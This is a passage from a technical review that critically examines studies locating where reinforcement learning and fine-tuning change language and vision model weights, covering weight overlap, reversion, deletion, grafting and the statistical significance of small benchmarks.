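Rounding alone could produce this combination, because every run from the same base model starts with the same small weights, whose stored values change most easily. Suppose each run visibly changes 85% of the smaller half of a matrix's weights and 24% of the larger half, and the runs have nothing else in common. The expected overlap would be 0.56, against 0.37 by chance, which is almost exactly what Zhu and colleagues found for the output projection. A preference this strong is realistic. *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports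 that in a Qwen3-8B model trained by reinforcement learning, 73% of the visible changes were among the smallest 30% of weights. Measuring the overlap separately for weights of similar size would show whether anything besides rounding is involved.

### The geometry account and the rotation test

Zhu and colleagues think there is more to it, and that rounding only amplifies a preference that comes from the pretrained weights. Their explanation has three steps. First, reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers and limits how much an update can alter their probabilities. If $K$ bounds the KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) between the model before and after an update, then for small updates

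$$\|\Delta W\|_F\lesssim\sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}}$$

where $\mu$ is the lowest curvature, or sensitivity of those probabilities, along the directions the update uses. Second, pretraining has given each matrix some directions with large singular values, which strongly affect the output. They argue that a limited update will avoid these and follow directions of low curvature. Third, rounding hides the smallest changes.

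The inequality limits an update's length but not its direction, so the second step doesn't follow from the first. To support the second step, Zhu and colleagues identified each matrix's principal weights, the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of the base matrix. Reinforcement learning changed these weights less often than expected by chance. But principal weights tend to be large, and rounding hides changes to large weights. When the researchers excluded the small principal weights, the overlap between principal and changed weights dropped further, which rounding would also explain.

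They also trained the 1.5B R1 distillation for 320 steps with some of its weights frozen. Training only the principal half of the weights gave an average of 53.8 on four maths benchmarks, against 55.4 for training the other half and 57.4 for training all of them. This modestly supports the account. The model computes with bf16 weights even during training, so an update to a large weight may have no effect for many steps. This rounding could also contribute to the gap.

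In their most direct test, Zhu and colleagues rotated the value and output projections inside each head in layers 20 and 25 of Qwen3-4B-Base, which leaves the layers' function unchanged. They also changed the order of the heads in layer 20. After reinforcement learning, the overlap with a run from the original model fell to chance in those two layers and stayed high in the others. They call this strong causal evidence that the pretrained geometry is the source of the preference.

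The result rules out the possibility that the architecture or the training program always favours certain rows, because rotating the weights would then have made no difference. But the overlap would have collapsed even if both models had learned exactly the same thing. Under SGD, a model with output projection $W_OR$, where $R$ is the rotation, would learn the change $\Delta W_O R$. This change has the same effect as $\Delta W_O$ had on the original model, but its large and small entries are in different places. Under Adam, the rotation also alters the course of training, because Adam treats each weight separately.

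Rotation also removes the pattern of small weights that rounding depends on. For example, rotating two columns of a head's output projection by 45 degrees, one with weights of 0.001 and the other with weights of 0.02, gives columns of about 0.015 and 0.013. A more informative experiment would train two models from the same rotated weights. High overlap between their weight changes would confirm that the locations depend on the starting weights, but separating the effects of geometry and rounding would still require comparing the changes before rounding.

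### Supervised and reinforcement training

Zhu and colleagues also argue that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change different parts of the weights. In their comparisons, supervised fine-tuning rotated the leading singular vectors much further than reinforcement learning did and altered the singular values more. It also concentrated its changes in the principal weights, which reinforcement learning tended not to change. One comparison used two models trained separately from Qwen3-14B-Base to similar maths scores, so the contrast isn't just due to one model learning more maths.

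Shen and colleagues found a similar contrast in Qwen3-8B. They added on-policy distillation to the comparison, in which the model generates its own answers and a stronger model supplies a target for every token.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | On-policy distillation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen3-8B-Base | The supervised model | The supervised model |
| Steps | About 5,375 | 299 | 1,023 |
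| Learning rate | 0.00001, falling to 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| Rotation in a representative layer | Over 10° | About 1° | Under 0.5° |
| Visible changes among the smallest 30% of weights | 32% | 54% | 73% |

The supervised run's learning rates add up to about 0.029, against 0.001 for reinforcement learning, so a weight pushed steadily in one direction could have moved 29 times as far. The last row is also misleading for the supervised run. Because that run visibly changed 93% of all weights, its share had to fall between about 25% and 32%, no matter which weights it changed.

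But the learning rate doesn't fully explain how far the weights move. At the same learning rate, on-policy distillation moved them further than reinforcement learning in less than a third as many steps. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning changed the weights much more than reinforcement learning, even with the same learning rate and amount of data.

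Gradient consistency is a likely reason. In the optimizer study, Mukherjee and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each new gradient and the running average of earlier ones. The similarity was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning and −0.007 in reinforcement learning. Large gradients dominate this measure, so it doesn't describe every weight, but it suggests that supervised fine-tuning pushes weights in one direction much more steadily than reinforcement learning does.

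Mukherjee and colleagues suggested in 2025 that reinforcement learning changes few weights mainly because the training text is close to what the model would write. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) challenged this explanation in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*. They distilled larger Llama and Qwen2.5 models into smaller ones, varying whether the teacher or the student wrote the text and keeping the other settings fixed. In the main Llama experiments, between 85% and 90% of the weights stayed unchanged at a learning rate of 0.00001, and between 52% and 60% at 0.00005. Using the student's own text never left more weights unchanged than using the teacher's.

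These were all distillation runs, and each teacher came from the same family as its student, so the teacher's text may have been fairly familiar to the student. Still, the result makes it hard to treat a small number of changed weights as a sign that a model learned from its own answers. It also suggests that findings about where reinforcement learning changes weights may not apply to the R1 distillations, which combined supervised training with high learning rates.

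### Comparing with unrelated training

If a coding run and a maths run from the same base model both change a component, we can't tell from the change alone whether that component is the source of either skill. The change might come from the optimizer, the starting weights, or something that both runs taught. In the overlap experiments, runs with different data and algorithms did change many of the same weights.

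This is the reason to include a control run on unrelated data, with several seeds for each kind of data. All runs should use the same optimizer, learning rate, number of steps, batch size and text length.

One could then subtract the unrelated change from the change of interest, or compare their sizes. Subtraction can mislead. If $\Delta_1$ is the change of interest, $\Delta_2$ the unrelated one and $c$ their cosine similarity,

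$$\|\Delta_1-\Delta_2\|_F^2=\|\Delta_1\|_F^2+\|\Delta_2\|_F^2-2c\,\|\Delta_1\|_F\|\Delta_2\|_F$$

When $c$ is near zero, as it was between the runs in *Sparsity Curse*, there is no shared change to remove, and subtracting only mixes the second run's change into the first. An invented example shows how this affects a ranking.

| Component | Norm after maths training | Norm after training on recipes | Ratio | Norm after subtraction |
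|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output projection | 8 | 7 | 1.1 | 10.6 |
| Value projection | 3 | 1 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

The ratio picks out the value projection, which moved three times as far in maths training as in recipe training. Subtraction makes the output projection look even more important. Subtraction reduces the norm only if the cosine $c$ is greater than $\|\Delta_2\|_F/(2\|\Delta_1\|_F)$, so one should check $c$ first. It could help with a uniform change such as the 40% growth in the R1 distillations. If an unrelated run also multiplied the output projection by 1.4, both differences would contain 0.4 times the base matrix, which subtraction would cancel.

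One could fine-tune Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with DeepSeek's settings on equally long texts that contain no worked reasoning. If the output projection again moved unusually far and grew by about 40%, its large change in the R1 pair would no longer be evidence about reasoning. Shao and Wu's four tests do not include this run.

The control would miss a component that both kinds of training need. For example, recipes and proofs both require the model to keep track of earlier text, so a component that does this might change equally in both runs and still be essential to the proofs. Two changes can also have equal norms but different effects. An output projection could move by 8 in each run but learn to pass on intermediate results in one and ingredients in the other. Like any comparison of weights, the control would also miss a matrix that barely changed but now receives different inputs.

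## Undoing a component's changes, and how that differs from deleting it

The most direct way to find out whether a component's change matters is to undo it and test the model again. Deleting the component is a different experiment, because it also removes whatever the component did before fine-tuning.

### Mixing base and tuned weights

Reversion and retention both produce a hybrid of the two models. Give each weight a switch $m$, equal to 1 to keep the tuned value and 0 to restore the base value:

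$$W_{\text{hybrid}}=W_{\text{base}}+m\odot\Delta W$$

To revert a component, set its switches to 0 and all the others to 1. To retain it, do the opposite.

Retaining a component is the same operation as reverting everything else, so

$$\text{Rec}(C)=1-\frac{\text{Nec}(\text{everything except }C)}{A(\text{tuned})-A(\text{base})}$$

The two tests therefore undo different sets of changes, and the result of one doesn't determine the result of the other.

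"Everything else" includes biases and normalization gains, which are easy to overlook. Liao and colleagues kept the output projection's tuned bias both when they reverted CLIP's value and output projections and when they retained them, so the two operations were not exact opposites. This made little difference here, since restoring all the biases lowered the retained model's accuracy on charts from 82.2% to 81.9%.

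The choice of which matrices to revert together matters more. Suppose fine-tuning only doubled the output projection and halved the value projection. These changes cancel out, but reverting the output projection alone would halve the attention block's output and could easily lower accuracy, so a change with no net effect would appear necessary. Treating the two projections as one component, as Liao and colleagues did, avoids this.

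### Five experiments on CLIP

Liao and colleagues fine-tuned the last six blocks of CLIP's image network and kept its text side fixed. Besides the synthetic financial charts, they used photographs of flowers (Flowers102) and aircraft, and satellite images (EuroSAT). They repeated the flower experiment on a smaller version of the network, ViT-B/16. In the table, VO means the value and output projections together, and drops in performance are in percentage points.

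| Setting | Accuracy before and after tuning | Cost of reverting VO | Recovery from VO alone | Cost of reverting MLP | Recovery from MLP alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 13.6%, 98.5% | 0.0 | 81% | 1.4 | 99% |
| Flowers102 | 78.7%, 99.0% | 1.5 | 55% | 5.0 | 86% |
| EuroSAT | 47.0%, 97.7% | 1.0 | 87% | 2.4 | 96% |
| Aircraft | 31.1%, 74.3% | 6.1 | 43% | 12.7 | 68% |
| Flowers102, ViT-B/16 | 69.7%, 97.4% | 3.0 | 44% | 12.4 | 81% |

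The query and key projections contributed less. Alone, they recovered between 13% and 35% of the gain, and reverting them lowered performance by at most 3.6 points.

The contrast is most extreme for the charts and much weaker for aircraft. Liao and colleagues count an accuracy loss of up to five points as low, but this threshold is more lenient where tuning improved accuracy less. On Flowers102, reverting the MLP changes lowered accuracy by 4.95 points, which is just under the limit but almost a quarter of the 20.3 points that tuning had added.

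The results also contradicted Liao and colleagues' predictions. They expected that reverting the VO changes would lower performance only slightly and that retaining them would recover at most 25% of the gain, while the MLP changes would recover at least half. All five VO recoveries were well above 25%.

### Why costs and recoveries don't add up

With two components, $C$ and $D$, there are four possible models: one with neither change, one with each change alone, and one with both. Call their scores $S_0$, $S_C$, $S_D$ and $S_{CD}$. The total gain is $G=S_{CD}-S_0$, and the interaction is

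$$I=S_{CD}-S_C-S_D+S_0$$

A little algebra then gives

$$\text{Nec}(C)+\text{Nec}(D)=G+I,\qquad \text{Rec}(C)+\text{Rec}(D)=1-\frac{I}{G}$$

The performance drops from undoing each set of changes add up to the total gain, and the recoveries add up to 100%, only if the interaction is zero. The first three rows below are invented. In the last row, $C$ is the VO changes in the chart model and $D$ is all of that model's other changes.

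| Case | Neither | Only C | Only D | Both | Costs of reverting C, D | Recoveries from C, D | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20 | 50 | 30 | 60 | 30, 10 | 75%, 25% | 0 |
| Redundant | 20 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0, 0 | 100%, 100% | −40 |
| Each needs the other | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 40, 40 | 0%, 0% | +40 |
| CLIP on charts | 13.6 | 82.2 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 0, 16.3 | 81%, 100% | −68.6 |

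Reverting one component at a time would make both look unimportant in the redundant case, as would retaining one at a time in the third case. Recoveries also can't be read as shares of a skill, since those in the last row add up to 181%.

### A ceiling on accuracy

Some of this redundancy comes from the way accuracy works. CLIP scores each possible label, and its answer is right when the correct label's margin, its score minus the highest score among the other labels, is positive. Suppose an image starts with a margin of −3, the VO changes add 4 and the MLP changes add 9. Either set alone is enough to correct the answer, so the two look redundant when measured by accuracy, even though their effects on the margin add.

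Liao and colleagues also measured margins. On the charts, reverting the VO changes left accuracy at 98.5% but lowered the average margin from 7.58 to 6.06. The average margin also fell in the other four settings, by 1.0 to 2.9. Retaining the VO changes recovered only 23% to 28% of the improvement in margin, while retaining the MLP changes recovered 47% to 69%.

The recoveries for VO, MLP, and the query and key projections add up to between 1.30 and 2.18 when measured by accuracy, but to between 0.84 and 1.12 when measured by margin. The margin totals are close to what independent contributions would give. Interactions could still cancel out in these averages, but much of the apparent redundancy seems to come from answers that were correct by a wide margin.

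The results for cross-entropy loss, which depends on the probability of the correct label, fall in between. Reverting the VO changes had no clear effect on loss for charts or EuroSAT and raised it in the other three settings. Retaining them recovered 49% to 82% of the improvement in loss, and retaining the MLP changes recovered 70% to 99%.

A study of reasoning could likewise measure the probability that a model assigns to a correct solution. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so with one answer per problem, accuracy can only change in steps of about 3.3 points.

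### Comparing sets of equal size

The MLPs in these models have four times as many weights as the value and output projections (VO), which could partly explain the MLPs' higher recoveries. Liao and colleagues had no control set the same size as the MLPs. Their ten random sets are each the same size as VO, and so are the query and key projections together, which provide another comparison. The table gives the share of the improvement in loss that each set recovered.

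| Setting | VO | Random sets, average | Query and key projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 0.745 | 0.555 | 0.466 |
| Flowers102 | 0.629 | 0.344 | 0.241 |
| EuroSAT | 0.820 | 0.609 | 0.464 |
| Aircraft | 0.504 | 0.280 | 0.233 |
| Flowers102, ViT-B/16 | 0.484 | 0.260 | 0.113 |

VO ranked first in every setting, but a random sixth of the changed weights still recovered 26% to 61% of the improvement, always more than the query and key projections did. Without the random sets for comparison, someone might have taken the query and key projections' 46% recovery on EuroSAT as evidence that they were important.

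The random sets match VO in the number of weights but not in how far those weights moved. Each set also keeps about a sixth of the changes in every matrix, so it resembles a weak, noisy version of the whole update. Comparing complete matrices of equal size, such as VO with the query and key projections, avoids the second problem.

Two components with high recoveries might still correct different mistakes, so Liao and colleagues looked at the images that CLIP had got wrong before tuning. On charts, 79% of these images were corrected both by the VO changes alone and by the MLP changes alone. This overlap was 81% on EuroSAT, 52% on Flowers102, 25% on aircraft and 40% on the smaller network. In each setting, it was 2 to 11 percentage points higher than expected if the corrections were unrelated. That excess doesn't show that the two sets of changes work in the same way, because almost any useful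 change will correct the easier images.

All five experiments used the same training recipe, which changed the weights very little. In the chart model, the typical change was less than 1% of a matrix's norm, so each hybrid stayed close to the two models it combined. In four of the R1 distillations, however, the output projections grew by about 40%. Mixing weights that differ this much could damage a model whether or not the model had learned anything from the change.

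### When later layers compensate

Later layers can also hide the loss of an earlier part by compensating for it, since they still run after the intervention and receive different inputs. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled one attention layer of a language model at a time and found that another layer often compensated. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same with individual attention heads, especially in later layers, though the compensation was rarely complete.

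*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes three attention heads in GPT-2 small that help the model supply the name "Mary" after reading "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The correct name's average lead over the wrong one was originally 2.57, and disabling all three heads changed it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads made up for the loss. Disabling the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects. To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measure each head's effect with the main heads present and again with them disabled, and look for heads whose effect grows. The second measurement is needed to distinguish a backup that does nothing in the intact model from a useless head.

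In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) doubt that backups switch on at all. They argue that some later components always oppose an earlier one, and that weakening the earlier component also weakens the opposition. To test this, they gradually changed the signal from one or two key neurons while four chat models judged statements true or false. A component that switches on should respond suddenly, but most of the later ones changed in proportion to the signal. Of the 81 they tested, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those worked against the key neurons. These proportions may not hold elsewhere, because the researchers chose components whose outputs were recognizably about truth or falsity.

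These studies disabled components instead of reverting them, but later layers can compensate for a reversion in the same way. Under either explanation, a component's measured necessity reflects only the damage that the rest of the network did not compensate for. Reverting two components together, as well as separately, can reveal some of the damage that compensation hides.

### What deletion removes

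Reversion removes only the weight difference, while deletion removes the base weights as well:

$$A(\text{tuned})-A(\text{deleted})=\text{Nec}(C)+\bigl[A(\text{reverted})-A(\text{deleted})\bigr]$$

The term in brackets measures how much the tuned model relies on the component's old weights. It can be large even when the component's change contributes nothing.

The CLIP study contains a good example. Liao and colleagues looked for directions in the VO changes that matched descriptions of financial charts, then removed 56 of them from the chart model. For a direction $u$, they replaced a head's part of the output projection with

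$$(I-uu^{\top})\,W_O^h$$

which stops the head from writing anything along $u$, whether it learned to do so before or during fine-tuning. On average, the tuned head's total strength along these directions was 28 times that of the change alone. Accuracy fell by 2.9 points, although undoing every VO change had cost nothing. The loss therefore probably came from CLIP's earlier abilities. Removing random directions from the same heads cost almost nothing, so the selected directions did matter to the model, just not necessarily because of what fine-tuning had added.

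### Shao and Wu's destruction test

In their fourth test, a deletion, Shao and Wu disabled one type of matrix in blocks 5 to 30 of Qwen2.5-32B's 64 blocks, then asked the model for a short paragraph about the importance of reading books. They graded the output from I to IV: nonsense, grammatical but irrelevant text, a relevant answer without sound reasoning, and correct reasoning. They chose this range because disabling any type of matrix in more blocks often produced nonsense.

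When the output projections were set to zero, the model still wrote a relevant paragraph, which was rated III. Setting the query, key or any MLP projection to zero produced nonsense. Shao and Wu conjectured that the output projection is mainly responsible for reasoning and the other parts for conversation, though they describe this evidence as weaker than the rest.

The test can't support that division, because zeroing the output projection produces exactly the same model as zeroing the value projection. With its bias $b_V^h$ included, a head's output before the output projection is

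$$r_i^h=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}^h\,(W_V^h x_j+b_V^h)$$

If $W_V^h$ and $b_V^h$ are both zero, so is $r_i^h$, and the output projection has nothing to pass on. If $W_O$ is zero, the block's output is zero whatever the heads compute, because Qwen2.5's output projection has no bias of its own. In both cases the attention block adds nothing to the residual stream, and the two models will give the same answer to every prompt. (If one zeroed $W_V$ but left its bias, each head would output $b_V^h$ for every token, since the attention shares add up to one. The block would then add the same constant vector everywhere.)

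The same reasoning reduces Shao and Wu's seven zeroing experiments to three.

| Matrix set to zero | Effect in each disabled block | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Value or output projection | Attention adds nothing | III |
| Query or key projection | Every head averages all tokens so far equally | I |
| Gate, up or down projection | The MLP adds nothing | I |

In the first row, the output projection is zero, so the results of the query, key and value projections can't reach the rest of the network. Anything the row shows about the output projection therefore applies to the value projection too, yet the conjecture puts them on opposite sides. The model also still wrote a relevant paragraph, which undermines the claim that conversation depends on the query and key projections in these blocks. The nonsense in the second row must come from the misleading averages that the heads added to the stream.

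Shao and Wu also replaced matrices with random numbers. This test does distinguish the two projections, since the model scored III with random output projections and II with random value projections. But that is a difference of one grade on one conversation, and another set of random numbers might reverse it. Shao and Wu say they saw similar patterns in other conversations, but they don't give those results.

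More seriously, they never measured reasoning after deleting anything. To show that the output projection serves reasoning more than conversation, they needed to show that deleting it damages reasoning more. Even a collapse in maths scores would be hard to interpret, since a model without attention in 26 blocks has far fewer chances to carry the numbers in a problem between tokens. The test also didn't involve a tuned model, so it can't show what reasoning training changed.

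None of Shao and Wu's four tests reverts the output projection in a reasoning model (their merging test is a form of retention), although reverting it would be the natural way to check whether its change is necessary. One could restore Qwen2.5-14B's output projections in the 14B R1 distillation and measure accuracy on maths. Because the projections grew by about 40% in training, a second run should restore the base weights multiplied by 1.4. If accuracy collapsed in the first run but not in the second, the model would need the larger scale and little else from the change.

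### Finding a component and changing it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) showed in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that editing a component and watching a behaviour change can mislead us about whether the component is responsible for that behaviour. They studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, gives correctly, such as which country a university is in. To find where the model stored a fact, they used causal tracing, which adds noise to the name in the prompt and then restores the original activations at a few layers. If the right answer returns, those activations carried the information. They then tried to change the fact with ROME, a method that edits the down projection of one MLP.

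Editing the layers identified by tracing worked no better than editing others. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits, edits worked slightly less well for facts with stronger tracing results (correlation −0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised that only to 94.8%. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But the result also held for other editing methods and goals, where the choice of layer explained much less and tracing still added at most about 3 percentage points. Hase and colleagues suggested that many layers could store a fact, but only some happen to do so.

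In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) chose the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Simple edits to those heads made the model more truthful, while the same edits to random heads mostly did nothing. But when they trained the edit to work as well as possible for each set of heads, the random sets often did just as well. They also edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and for five of them, the edit worked as well as training the output projections throughout the model.

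In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ruled out errors in finding the right components by choosing the location in advance. They taught two language models facts about invented authors while changing only a random 10% of the MLPs' value vectors (the vectors that the down projection adds to the stream). Then they trained the models to forget those facts, changing either the same vectors or a different 10%. With four forgetting methods, changing the same vectors gave no significant advantage.

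Location may matter more for whether the forgetting lasts. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (*LACUNA*, 2026) also stored invented personal details in known weights, then tried to make the models reveal them again after a little more training. Models leaked fewer email addresses after a method restricted to the right weights than after three methods that weren't given the location, but for phone and driver's licence numbers the restricted method was no more resistant than the best of the three. The methods also differed in how they trained the model, so location may not explain the whole difference. Guo, Syed and colleagues (*Mechanistic Unlearning*, 2025) likewise found that how components are chosen strongly affects how well an edit lasts. They favour editing the MLPs that look a fact up over the components that later extract it, because they expect that someone could find another way to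 extract a fact that remains in the residual stream.

A behaviour can also disappear while the weight change that produced it stays in place. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) describes models whose weights researchers had edited to steer their behaviour. Further fine-tuning sometimes reversed much of the edit's effect, but it undid only 0.4% of the weight edit itself on average, and never more than 2%. Comparing the weights would therefore show the edit almost intact even in models that had lost much of its effect.

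## Copying components into another model

A graft copies a component's weights from one model (the donor) into another model of the same shape (the host), without further training. If the host is the donor's base model, grafting is the same as retention, so it tests whether the component's change is sufficient for the ability. The host can also be another model trained from the same base, such as an instruction-tuned version.

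### Shao and Wu's merging test

For their second test, Shao and Wu copied one group of matrices at a time from the 1.5B R1 distillation into its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They then gave the resulting models the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

| Weights copied into the base model | Accuracy | Problems solved | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.067 | 2 | 2,421 |
| Output projection | 0.200 | 6 | 5,418 |
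| Query, key and value projections | 0.000 | 0 | 2,058 |
| MLP | 0.000 | 0 | 15,532 |
| All (the R1 distillation itself) | 0.233 | 7 | 11,892 |

Shao and Wu had expected a model combined this way to produce nonsense. Instead, the model with the new output projections solved four more problems than the base model. The fully distilled model solved five more than the base model, so replacing the output projections alone recovered 80% of the gain. On a problem about how long a woman's morning walk would take, the model with the new output projections correctly answered 204 minutes. The model with the new query, key and value projections answered 12, and the one with the new MLPs repeated phrases about walking speeds. After this test, they were confident that the output projection is the key component for reasoning.

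The MLP graft was riskier than the output projection graft because it replaced more than 17 times as many weights, and the resulting model couldn't write a sentence. That failure is weak evidence about whether the tuned MLPs help with reasoning in the network they came from.

### Six problems against two

Accuracy tripled, but that is a difference of only four problems. Suppose the graft made no difference. The eight correct answers would then fall at random among the 60 attempts, and the chance that exactly $k$ of them belonged to the base model would be

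$$P(k)=\frac{\binom{30}{k}\binom{30}{8-k}}{\binom{60}{8}}$$

This gives 0.101 for $k=2$, 0.024 for $k=1$ and 0.002 for $k=0$, or 0.127 in total. Doubling the total to allow for an equally large difference in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.25. This calculation is Fisher's exact test, and it works for the other rows too.

| Comparison | Problems solved | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and output projection graft | 2, 6 | 0.25 |
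| Base model and full R1 distillation | 2, 7 | 0.15 |
| Base model and query, key and value graft | 2, 0 | 0.49 |
| Query, key and value graft and output projection graft | 0, 6 | 0.02 |

Fisher's test ignores that both models attempted the same problems. A paired test uses only the problems that only one of them solved, and the totals don't show how many there were. If the grafted model still solved both problems the base model solved, all four differences favour the graft, and the chance of such a one-sided result in either direction is $2\times(1/2)^4=0.125$. If it lost one problem and gained five, the p-value is 0.22.

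Thirty problems are too few for these p-values to rule out an effect of the graft, since the same test can't distinguish even the full R1 distillation from its base model. An 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 6.7% to 20% at the usual 5% level would require about 100 problems per model. The only comparison in the table with a small p-value is between the two attention grafts, and that difference could arise because copying the output projection does less damage rather than because it adds more reasoning.

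Shao and Wu write that they did not focus on classical significance tests, and that consistent results from several kinds of test establish their findings instead. Agreement between tests supports a hypothesis only if each test would probably have come out differently if the hypothesis were false.

### The failure at 7B

When Shao and Wu repeated the test on the 7B pair, copying the output projection made the answers longer but no longer notably improved accuracy on difficult maths problems. It didn't reduce accuracy either, whereas the other grafts still did considerable damage.

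They blame the mismatch between the two models' normalization gains, which was larger at 7B than at 1.5B. Copying the gains along with the output projection didn't help. They suggest this was because the base model's other weights were incompatible with the new gains.

Each gain scales one entry of the residual stream for all the matrices that read it. Suppose fine-tuning halved a gain and doubled what the output projection writes to that entry. The two changes would cancel in the tuned model, but copying only the output projection would give the base model a signal twice as strong as intended. Copying the gain as well would fix that signal but halve everything other components send through the same entry.

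This explanation could explain away almost any failed graft, so it needs a separate test. One could copy only the normalization gains into the 7B base model. If its accuracy hardly changed, the mismatch would be too small to explain the failure. The growth of the output projection can't easily explain the failure, because He and Cao found almost the same growth in both pairs.

### Incompatible or irrelevant

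A graft can fail even when the component's change is essential in the donor. Consider an attention head with two internal entries that receives one number and returns one number:

$$W_V^{\text{base}}=\begin{bmatrix}1\\0\end{bmatrix},\quad W_O^{\text{base}}=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad W_V^{\text{tuned}}=\begin{bmatrix}0\\2\end{bmatrix},\quad W_O^{\text{tuned}}=\begin{bmatrix}0&1\end{bmatrix}$$

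The base head multiplies its input by 1, and the tuned head multiplies it by 2. The tuned head also stores its information in the second entry of the value vector instead of the first. Copying only the tuned output projection into the base head makes the head return 0, because that projection reads the second entry, which is empty. Copying only the value projection also gives 0, because the base output projection still reads the first entry. Copying either matrix alone therefore makes the head worse than it was, although copying both transfers the whole change.

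Fine-tuning rarely moves information this cleanly, but a partial rotation has a milder version of the same effect. Shao and Wu's second graft separated the value projection from its output projection in this way, so the graft's score of zero is weak evidence that the query, key and value projections don't matter.

Whether a graft works also depends on what the host can already do. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) taught language models made-up facts about which actors had appeared together in films. They trained one model on sentences in only one order, such as "Werner Herzog starred in a movie with Nicolas Cage", and another on both orders. Models that learn such a fact in one order usually can't recall it in the other. The first model had therefore learned the form of the task but not the reversed facts, which made it a well-matched host.

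Nief and colleagues swapped weights only while the model processed the last token before the answer. In Gemma and Llama models, copying the output projections and MLPs worked nearly as well as copying all the attention matrices and MLPs, and leaving out the output projections clearly lowered accuracy. This is some of the best independent evidence that output projections can carry what a model learns. But the experiments tested recall of facts rather than reasoning skills, the MLPs were needed too, and the host model already had suitable attention weights. With an untrained host, they also had to copy attention weights from a model that could do the task. The same route for recalling facts was much weaker in GPT2-XL and Pythia.

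### Grafting layers into instruction-tuned hosts

Reasoning scores are hard to interpret when components are copied into a base model. *Position (2025)* argues that it is unclear whether a base model's outputs are genuine attempts at a correct answer. A copied component might therefore raise the score merely by getting the model to attempt the problem.

For this reason, Lee and colleagues, who assembled the six matched sets of models described earlier, used the instruction-tuned model in each set as the host. They copied a run of neighbouring layers from the reasoning model, including every matrix and normalization gain in them. To choose the layers, they measured displacement (the shift in a layer's place in the model's pattern of similarities) on 87 problems from MATH-500, which they call MATH-87, and took the longest run of layers in which displacement was at least 70% of its peak. The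 chosen runs covered between 15% and 35% of each model.

Averaged over the six hosts, accuracy rose on all three benchmarks. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over three rounds of generating answers.

| Benchmark | Average gain, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-87 | 3.2 | 0.8 to 5.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 4.2 | 1.8 to 6.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 5.1 | 1.2 to 9.1 |

Equally wide grafts from other layers of the same donor are a more telling comparison. Grafts that didn't overlap the chosen layers lowered accuracy on average, and accuracy rose with the amount of overlap. The chosen layers did better than the average of the other positions in all 18 combinations of host and benchmark, but the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in only 8.

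Total accuracy can hide losses, so Lee and colleagues also tracked individual problems. After receiving the chosen layers, the hosts still solved 91.9% of the problems they had solved before, compared with 82.2% after grafts that didn't overlap those layers. They also solved 18.1% of the problems they had previously failed, compared with 10.0% after the other grafts. Some losses in both groups must come from random variation, since even an ungrafted model won't solve exactly the same problems twice. That variation affects both kinds of graft, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

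There were exceptions on AIME 2024, where accuracy fell by 1.9 points in the Llama host and 0.6 points in the 14B Ministral host. The Llama host also stayed close to zero on both AIME sets, even though its MATH-87 accuracy rose by about 7 points.

Accuracy rose by 0.7 to 3.6 points in five of the six hosts on the 413 MATH-500 problems that Lee and colleagues had not used to choose the layers. These gains are small compared with the donors' lead over the hosts. In the three sets whose donors are R1 distillations, the graft closed 10% to 21% of the gap between host and donor.

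| Host | Before graft | After graft | Donor | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 83.5% | 85.5% | 93.0% | 21% |
| Llama 8B | 50.1% | 53.8% | 86.0% | 10% |
| Qwen 14B | 80.4% | 82.6% | 93.7% | 17% |

The chosen layers can therefore improve reasoning in another model, but most of the donor's advantage on these problems did not come with them.

The choice of layers also depended on the threshold and on the problems used to select them. Lee and colleagues raised the threshold from 70% to 85% for the Llama set because the original rule would have replaced 15 of its 32 layers. In the Qwen 7B set, raising the threshold to 80% would have selected layers 4–7 instead of layers 12–18. They didn't test grafts at these alternative positions. Choosing layers with AIME problems instead of MATH-87 worked less well, even when they tested the grafts on the same AIME problems. On AIME 2025,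 the layers chosen this way beat the average of three random positions in only one of the six hosts.

### Choosing layers by how much they changed

Displacement had almost no relation to weight change in these sets, so Lee and colleagues could test whether choosing where to graft by weight change works as well as choosing by displacement. They copied a run of layers of the same width from where the relative Frobenius distance between the base and reasoning models peaked. The changes in accuracy below are averages over the three benchmarks.

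| Host | Layers chosen by displacement | Change, in points | Layers chosen by weight change | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 16–24 | +8.3 | 0–8 | −7.4 |
| Qwen 7B | 12–18 | +4.6 | 18–24 | −0.8 |
| Ministral 8B | 25–31 | +3.6 | 1–7 | −5.5 |
| Llama 8B | 15–22 | +1.9 | 21–28 | −0.8 |
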